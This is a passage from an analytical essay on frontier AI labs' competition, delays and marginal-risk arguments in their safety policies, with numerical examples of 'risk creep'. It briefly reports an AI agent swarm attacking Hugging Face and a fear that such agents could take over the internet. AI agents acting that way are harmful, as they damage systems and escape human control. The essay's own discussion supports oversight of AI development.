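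Anthropic thus lost an important customer by refusing, and a competitor quickly replaced it. Yet Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the next few days. Some people may have chosen it because they admired the refusal, and others because the dispute had put it in the news. Neither reaction was to a new model, but together they show that a competitor considering a similar refusal would have to weigh losing a contract against possibly becoming more popular.

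### What the companies did in 2026

The leading companies' models are close enough in capability for a short delay to matter. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

These changes don't show that companies rush their releases in response to one another. If three companies each released a leading model every 21 weeks on evenly staggered schedules, the lead would change every seven weeks even if they ignored one another. Some of the score differences may also be too small to matter. To find out whether one company's release hurried a rival's, researchers would need a record of the release date the rival had planned before the first launch and of any tests the rival shortened or dropped afterward.

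Anthropic's change of policy in February is more direct evidence, because the company itself gave competition as a reason for it. But it also cited the difficulty of achieving the strongest protections alone. Under the revised text quoted by Axios, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company was responding to the state of the industry rather than to one identifiable release, and the new wording does not show that Anthropic weakened a safeguard on any particular product.

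Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies were responsible for the race because they had obstructed meaningful regulation for years. If he is right, the competitive pressure on companies comes partly from their own earlier choices, so they can't treat it as beyond their control.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company under strong competitive pressure can still hold back a model. Concern for the public may not have been the only reason. After the Hugging Face breach, another serious incident could have driven away customers and caused OpenAI more trouble with the authorities.

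The interruption was also short. By the end of November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon to very positive feedback, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. If 6.2 met the safety standards that 6.1 had failed, the delay may have worked as intended. To judge whether competition rushed the new version, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI fixed the earlier problems and whether it shortened any tests.

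According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic accepted a commercial loss while its rivals kept working, which is evidence that competition doesn't always force companies to release models as fast as possible. However, the estimate of the loss comes from Anthropic, which wants credit for the delay.

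### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of its next large training run looks like a more deliberate test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the Epoch index, six weeks is most of the time a typical leader stays in front. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models.

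Anthropic is using the delay to reassign staff as well as secure its systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. But smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for part of the delay.

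Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when the training begins. The company also decides for itself when its security is good enough. However, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on October 26, before it listed its shares. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risks.

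The delay did not affect products already on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay is therefore evidence that a company can slow its next training run while competing hard with its current models. It doesn't show how rivals would respond if Anthropic stopped releasing models.

It also doesn't show that Anthropic is developing AI slowly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) covers a METR analysis which found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff, so its analysis is better evidence than a company's description of itself, although Anthropic removed a lot of detail from the published version. Rivalry may have contributed to the speed, but so may AI's growing usefulness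 in research, which would have helped Anthropic even without competitors.

### Whether rivals would welcome a withdrawal

Karnofsky's case against leaving the field depends on what the remaining companies want. He thinks too many people in AI either don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He suspects some would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history. In the interview with Wiblin, he therefore rejects the common view that everybody would like to slow down but feels forced to race. On his account, AI differs from littering, where even the people who litter would prefer a clean street.

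If Anthropic withdrew, such people would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit staff who want to work at the frontier. They act as if they were in the 10 percent row of the game described earlier, where developers race even though an agreement is available, so a careful company gains nothing by setting them an example.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

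Visible restraint could help in the 70 percent row, where each developer does what it expects the other to do. A company that stops at its own expense gives others a reason to believe it would keep an agreement. It could also persuade them that the danger is greater than they thought, because companies rarely give up income over a risk they don't think is real. But restraint has little of this effect if nobody can verify it, so the doubts about Anthropic's start date are important.

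Both arguments can be right, but about different companies. Karnofsky is describing developers who would race whatever others did, while Lifland hopes to influence governments and developers whose choice depends on what others do. An offer to stop if rivals also stop would avoid handing the lead to a developer determined to race, but it might never take effect. Fudan University describes a proposal of this kind, in which leading laboratories in several countries would pause together under verification. The rationale is that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider aims.

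Neither argument applies easily to a single comparable model. A company that keeps such a model off the market for three months loses some sales to rivals, but it keeps its researchers and its place in the field, so Karnofsky's objection applies only weakly. Holding the model back also sends a weak signal, because rivals can't easily distinguish restraint from an ordinary delay. To show restraint, the company would have to announce that the model was finished, explain what it was waiting for, and let an outsider confirm both.

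### The response to Amodei's proposal

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 offers a partial test of how rivals respond, because he asked them to slow down and committed his own company to a first step. He proposed this because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment.

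Anthropic promised on its own to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The other steps, shared limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries and then an international effort, depended on others. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

Rivals responded quickly. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. Critics called the informal agreement a cartel. These responses are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Karnofsky's view, that rivals would treat a careful company's hesitation only as an opportunity. But he gave the interview in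 July 2025, and the events of 2026 may have changed what the companies' leaders believed.

The promise about evaluators is better evidence of a race to the top than the spread of frameworks, because OpenAI matched a specific commitment soon after Anthropic made it. But both companies were reacting to the Hugging Face breach, and some restraint had begun before the essay appeared. On August 19, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" without any formal agreement, and compared this to racing drivers slowing down after an accident. OpenAI might therefore have invited evaluators in even without Anthropic's commitment.

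The commitment has also been hard to carry out. thezvi considers the evaluators' presence valuable but says the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Rivals kept releasing products. According to IBTimes Australia, in the first days of October Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI began to introduce a new GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT, and Google announced an agent for office work. Amodei had asked for slower growth in capabilities, not a halt to sales, and a cheaper or more convenient product is not necessarily more dangerous, so these releases do not contradict his proposal. But the companies gave up little in the short run by endorsing the essay.

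Anthropic asked more of its competitors on November 30, when it announced that it had delayed a training run. A few hours later, according to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Their proposal was for a shared rule and did not commit OpenAI to postponing its own next training run.

If rivals use Anthropic's six-week delay to get ahead, they are likely to start their next large training runs on schedule or early. If the delay encourages restraint, at least one of them is likely to postpone a run it could have started, for a reason other than a problem with its own model. The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic could check which happened if the companies show them the original plans and let them publish the dates.

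## What happens when every developer makes the same argument

Suppose a developer shows that all five premises hold for one release. Its model is comparable to a rival's and better safeguarded, most of its users come from that rival, the harms at stake fall when they switch, and nothing gets worse elsewhere. Other developers can then use the same argument to defend their next models, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

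If no release in such a series added to total risk, and nothing else changed, the whole series couldn't add to it either. But developers use a looser version of the argument. They accept a new model that is slightly more dangerous than a rival's, as long as the difference isn't "meaningful". Some policies also count models that rivals have not released yet in the comparison. And once two comparable models are on sale, each company can justify keeping its own on the market by pointing to the other's. These allowances have little effect on the risk from one release, but their combined effect can be large when every developer relies on them.

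### Baselines with and without modern AI

A developer can measure a new model's marginal risk against two baselines, as Alaga and Chen explain in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. The name is loose, since chatbots were already popular by then. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

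Suppose that out of every 1,000 amateurs who try to make a pathogen, 1 succeeds with the tools of 2023, 8 succeed with the best model now on sale, and 8.2 would succeed with a new model. The new model adds 7.2 successes compared with the 2023 tools (the pre-AI baseline) and 0.2 compared with the best model now on sale (the post-AI baseline). Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the smaller one would not learn that AI had made success eight times as likely.

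Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Some developers compare their models with human performance instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

Alaga and Chen are most concerned about a general move towards post-AI baselines. Each model could then look only slightly riskier than what came before, while their combined risk became unacceptable.

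### How small increases add up

Suppose five developers each release four models, and each model is 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one on sale at the time.

| Releases so far | Risk of the newest model (start = 100) | Points added by the newest model | Increase its developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | 6.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 163 | 7.8 | 5% |
| 15 | 208 | 9.9 | 5% |
| 20 | 265 | 12.6 | 5% |

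After 20 releases, each 5 percent riskier than the one before, the last model is about 2.65 times as risky as the starting model. If the starting model posed a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster, the last one poses about a 5.3 percent chance. Every developer has truthfully reported a 5 percent increase, even though the last release adds more than twice as much risk as each of the first few did.

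The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged this problem in 2025 and called it "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and think it is plausible, especially if no regulator monitors the total risk.

Comparing each release with a fixed baseline would expose the trend. If the five developers had to stay within 50 percent of the starting level, the first eight releases would pass and the ninth, at 155, would fail.

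The numbers are invented, and a real release can be safer than the one before it because safeguards also improve. But risk could rise this way without any developer intending it. If each developer tries only to match the riskiest model on sale but overestimates that model's risk by 5 percent, the result after twenty releases is the same. Such errors are unlikely to cancel out, for the commercial reasons given earlier.

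### What a stricter rule would prevent

The ratchet depends on tolerating small increases in risk. If every new model had to be safer than a rival's model already on sale, no new model could be riskier than all those already on the market.

OpenAI has such a rule. Any safeguards it lowers must remain more protective than the rival's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy in 2025 included a similar commitment. If two companies both followed such a rule, the one with stronger safeguards could lower them almost to the other's level, but the other could not then lower its own.

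A rule about safeguards doesn't limit capability, though. A model whose filters stop 60 percent of misuse attempts is better protected than one whose filters stop 50 percent, but it is still more dangerous if each successful attempt does twice as much harm as one against the other model.

Even a rule that each new model must be safer than the riskiest rival's can let total risk rise. Suppose five developers with equal shares of the market sell models that cause 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 harmful events per million sessions. The four safer developers could each switch to a model that causes 4.9 without breaking the rule, and the average would rise from 3 to about 4.9. The least responsible developer would then set the standard for everybody, which is what Williams and colleagues mean by a race to the bottom. To prevent this, each developer would have to compare its new model with the models its users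 would otherwise have used, including its own older ones.

Total harm also depends on how much people use AI. If each of twenty successive models caused 5 percent *less* harm per use than the one before, the last would cause about 36 percent as much harm per use as the original. If use tripled over the same period, total harm would still rise by about 8 percent. Each additional developer would also add another set of weights that could be stolen and another chance of losing control of a model.

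### When two developers cite each other

Two developers can also each justify a release by assuming the other will release. Suppose A and B have finished equally dangerous models and released neither. If both hold back, there are no serious incidents. If one releases, there are 10 a year, and if both do, there are 11, because most malicious users need only one model. A expects B to release, so it calculates that its own release would add one incident a year. B makes the same calculation about A. Both estimates are correct, and both companies release, which leads to 11 incidents a year that they could have prevented by holding back.

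A rule that counted only models already on sale would prevent this circular reasoning, because the first company to release such a model would have no rival's model to cite. Neither Anthropic's May 2025 policy nor OpenAI's April 2025 policy is that strict.

The problem returns once both models are on sale, because A and B can each say that withdrawing its own model would prevent only one incident a year. This matters for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover models already on the market as well as new ones. A company and its rival could both rely on the comparison in every report, and neither would ever have to justify the other ten incidents.

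Meta's 2025 framework has a similar problem. A model reaches the framework's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical, because the attack could happen with the other model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition, so Meta may not interpret it this way in practice.

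The circle also shows how much depends on the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis. When A decides alone, it can't avoid the ten incidents that B's model would cause, but A and B could avoid them by deciding together, as could a government with authority over both. However, no agreement can undo the release of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that relies on the comparison could report how much of the risk from other systems is permanent and how much would disappear if its rivals agreed to stop.

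### Policies that leave rivals' models out

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, ruled out accepting a catastrophic risk from its own model just because other models posed one too. Under the policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. It could relax its protections if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not because of what other companies' language models could do.

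The policy made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues describe it as a case in which a reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this exception with a much broader clause about rivals that lacked equivalent safeguards.

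Anthropic keeps part of the older approach by using a 2023 baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Rivals' newer models therefore don't affect whether Anthropic's model crosses the threshold, but rivals can still influence Anthropic's later decision about whether to go ahead.

Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, and it lists this among the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. If it keeps that promise, it won't loosen its filters for these weapons to match a rival's weaker ones.

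The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons not to use a fixed baseline everywhere. It could handicap a careful developer whose rivals have weaker protections, and companies might be unable to maintain it without common standards. It also doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes much cheaper, a comparison with the world of 2023 will wrongly count some of the resulting danger as an effect of AI.

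Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided part of this last problem, because it took account of better defences and newly public information. It handled open-weight models less well. If anyone can download a model that explains a dangerous technique, a developer that ignores that model would put effort into making its own model refuse to explain the technique, which may protect very few people.

A developer therefore needs both the comparison with today's models, to estimate what its own decision would change, and the comparison with a fixed date, to show how far the total risk has risen. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which baseline they use. They also want more transparency about the factors behind the risk, and preparations to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

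### Krueger's objections to marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger rejects the whole approach in *marginal risk is bs* (2026). He begins with a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic. He writes that its conduct obviously doesn't become acceptable if its staff learn that another laboratory is equally careless.

He is right about the laboratory, but a marginal-risk calculation gives the same answer. If the two laboratories' risks are independent, the second raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1 percent to 1.99 percent, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk. The example is a valid objection to a developer that mentions its rivals without doing the calculation. It is less relevant to a release that draws users away from a riskier product, because a second careless laboratory doesn't reduce the number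 of experiments at the first.

Biosecurity also offers a partial precedent for judging marginal risk. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more laboratory relatively low, while work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. But this research is strictly regulated, unlike frontier AI.

Krueger next objected that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A tenth of a risk of human extinction would still be unacceptable. A reader replied with the earlier example of two and three developers, in which the third adds less than 3 percentage points to a very high total. Krueger agreed that his analysis had been too naive. He also noted that developers' risks are correlated, which is another reason one developer's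 contribution can be smaller than its share.

The correction weakens his estimate but also reveals a worse problem with the measure. Suppose five developers each have an independent chance of causing a disaster, and a second disaster would add nothing to the first.

| Each developer's chance of causing a disaster | Total chance of disaster | Added by the fifth developer | Five such contributions added up |
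|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.90% | 0.96 points | 4.8 points |
| 80% | 99.97% | 0.13 points | 0.6 points |

A developer's marginal risk can shrink as the industry becomes more dangerous. A developer with an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster can report a smaller marginal risk than one with a 1 percent chance, because its rivals are almost certain to cause the disaster anyway. If all five developers reported their marginal risks, the total would be less than one percentage point, even though a disaster would be nearly certain.

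Krueger also points out that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. A company that couldn't justify one model 22 percent riskier than the last could release four over the same period, each about 5 percent riskier. This objection applies to any limit on single releases. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, and Krueger says he has not seen anyone propose one. It would have to cover the whole industry, because five companies that each added 5 percent a year, one after another, would raise the risk by 28 percent.

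For the same reason, he warns that ten companies could each add 1 percent to the risk in a month and together add 10 percent. That is true if each company builds on the last one's increase. If all ten released models 1 percent riskier than the same existing model, the riskiest model on sale would be only 1 percent riskier, although more people might be using models at that level.

Krueger's broadest objection is that the practice is "anti-cooperative". He argues that companies should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that making marginal risk a normal part of policy leads them away from such agreements. One reader objected that people build advanced AI because they hope to improve the odds of a good future, and do not rely on marginal risk at all. Krueger answered that he was criticising the concept's place in institutions, not any particular person's reasons.

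Whether comparing a model with rivals' models undermines cooperation depends on how a company uses the comparison. A company can calculate how much risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' models and still offer to stop if others do. But if its policy lets it proceed whenever rivals' models are as dangerous, its rivals know they can do the same, and none of them has to offer to stop.

### Why the transport rule does not carry over

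European transport regulation shows that comparing a new system with an existing one can work as a general rule. Under the GAMAB principle, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The rule doesn't allow even small increases in risk, so a series of new systems can't become gradually more dangerous.

It also assumes that society has accepted the existing level of risk. A railway operator can compare a new line with lines that have carried passengers for decades, and regulators know how many people have died on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against acceptance criteria set in advance, with a stable baseline. A rival's AI model may have been on sale for only four months, and its release may have been a mistake.

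Comparing a new system with an older one relies on whatever judgment people have already made about the older one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a new AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can establish the correct results for either. The paper mentions long-standing systems that people consider "safe by convention". If the convention is sound, it is useful to show that the replacement is no worse. Frontier models have no such convention yet, and companies have rarely said how much risk they would tolerate.

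The word "overall" in the rule lets a railway offset slightly more danger at one point with less danger at another. If AI developers could do the same, a model that gave more help with pathogens might pass because it also gave much better health advice. An AI version of the rule would probably have to apply to each serious danger separately.

Developers could adapt the rule by fixing a date and asking an outside body to judge whether the risk at that date was acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a weaker commitment, in which developers adopt standards as strict as the current ecosystem's and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That would stop developers from falling below the current level, but nobody has established that this level is good enough.

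### Responsibility when someone else would do it

The objections so far have been about whether total risk rises. A developer might show that its release leaves that risk unchanged and still face the moral question of whether it may take part in something harmful because others would do it anyway.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He observed that most people don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously as an excuse, but that people who judge actions mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute. He also distinguished it from other arguments that one person's contribution is insignificant.

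One of Glover's examples concerns contributions too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed anybody, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, under which each person is responsible for a hundredth of the harm that a hundred such acts cause together, even if nobody could detect that hundredth.

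The principle applies well to the ratchet. Each of the twenty releases added to the risk, so its developer can't dismiss that contribution for being small. The principle applies less easily to a harm that would have happened in full without the developer. If 10 incidents will occur whatever A does, A prevents none of them by abstaining.

Some philosophers reply that fairness matters as well as consequences. Glover contrasted someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others work harder, with someone who doesn't vote, which gives no one else extra work. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the reply that failing to do your part can be unfair even when it imposes no burden on anyone else.

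This reply has force when developers are making a joint effort to hold back. If four developers are withholding a dangerous capability and a fifth releases it, one of the four may be treating the other three unfairly if it follows the fifth. If all its rivals have already released the capability, a developer isn't treating any of them unfairly by doing the same, though it might still owe something to the public.

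Accepting the excuse publicly is also dangerous, even if it is sometimes valid, because people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that Glover discussed keeping such a principle secret from most people. AI companies that publish their safety policies can't do this. If one company announces that it may release a model because its marginal risk is small, every other company can quote it, including those that have never measured their own marginal risk.

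Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it alone had taken precautions. Yet the worker would have stayed well if four of the five had done so.

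Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and by that test no single mine caused the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions set the test aside when several companies contributed to a harm, and hold each one liable. A developer whose model contributed to a harm might be held liable in the same way, for example if several models helped someone make sexual images of a person without that person's consent. Williams and colleagues describe this as a real risk for companies, but they don't claim to offer a full legal analysis.

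The asbestos case is a better analogy for a developer that lowers its safeguards than for one that makes a safer release. A comparable model with better protections is more like a new mine that issues good masks and competes for workers with a mine that issues none. The new mine reduces exposure for workers who would otherwise have stayed at the old one, but not for those who work at both or had never been miners.

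A company's own records can also expose it to liability. If a developer identifies a risk, protects against it, and later weakens that protection because a rival's is weaker, it can hardly claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason not to weaken safeguards, but it may also make them reluctant to write down how dangerous they think their models are.

### Choosing in the world as it is

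A developer can reply that it controls only its own decision, and that a rule that would be best if everyone followed it can do harm when only one company does. If a rival's model causes 100 serious incidents a year, releasing a safer model might reduce the total to 90. Withholding the safer model won't make the rival withdraw its own, so there will be ten more incidents a year than if the company had released it. The people harmed in those incidents don't benefit from the company's refusal to set a bad precedent.

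The reply is strongest when the developer also tries to change the situation that makes the comparison necessary. Anthropic promises to disclose high absolute risk. It also argues that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. If countries do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards so that they don't compete by lowering them. Under such a system, a developer could no longer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

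Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match or exceed a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is significantly better and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. If every developer did this, the best affordable safeguards would spread instead of the weakest ones. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up, and the commitment doesn't cover protections that would cost it more than they cost the competitor.

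Critics want a company in this position to do much more than disclose and recommend. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, responds to Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. It argues that a company that thinks competitors are forcing it to charge ahead "should be begging world leaders to put an end to the suicide race" instead of painting a rosy picture of the technology.

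Critics who make this point accept that a company might be unable to stop alone, but question whether it acts as though it wants to. Supporting a law that would cost the company sales is better evidence that it wants to stop than supporting one it already complies with. A public offer to stop if named rivals also stopped, with outsiders checking, would be better evidence still. Disclosure makes people safer only if governments, customers or other companies act on it.

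Developers can also repeat this defence indefinitely. In the example of twenty releases, the last developer could use the same defence as the first, although the risk had grown by 165 percent. A company could prevent this by deciding in advance how much absolute risk would be too much, whatever its rivals were selling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits of this kind. One might be that the chance of cybercriminals using AI to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A limit in this form needs a fixed starting date, because otherwise each developer could measure the rise from the previous release.
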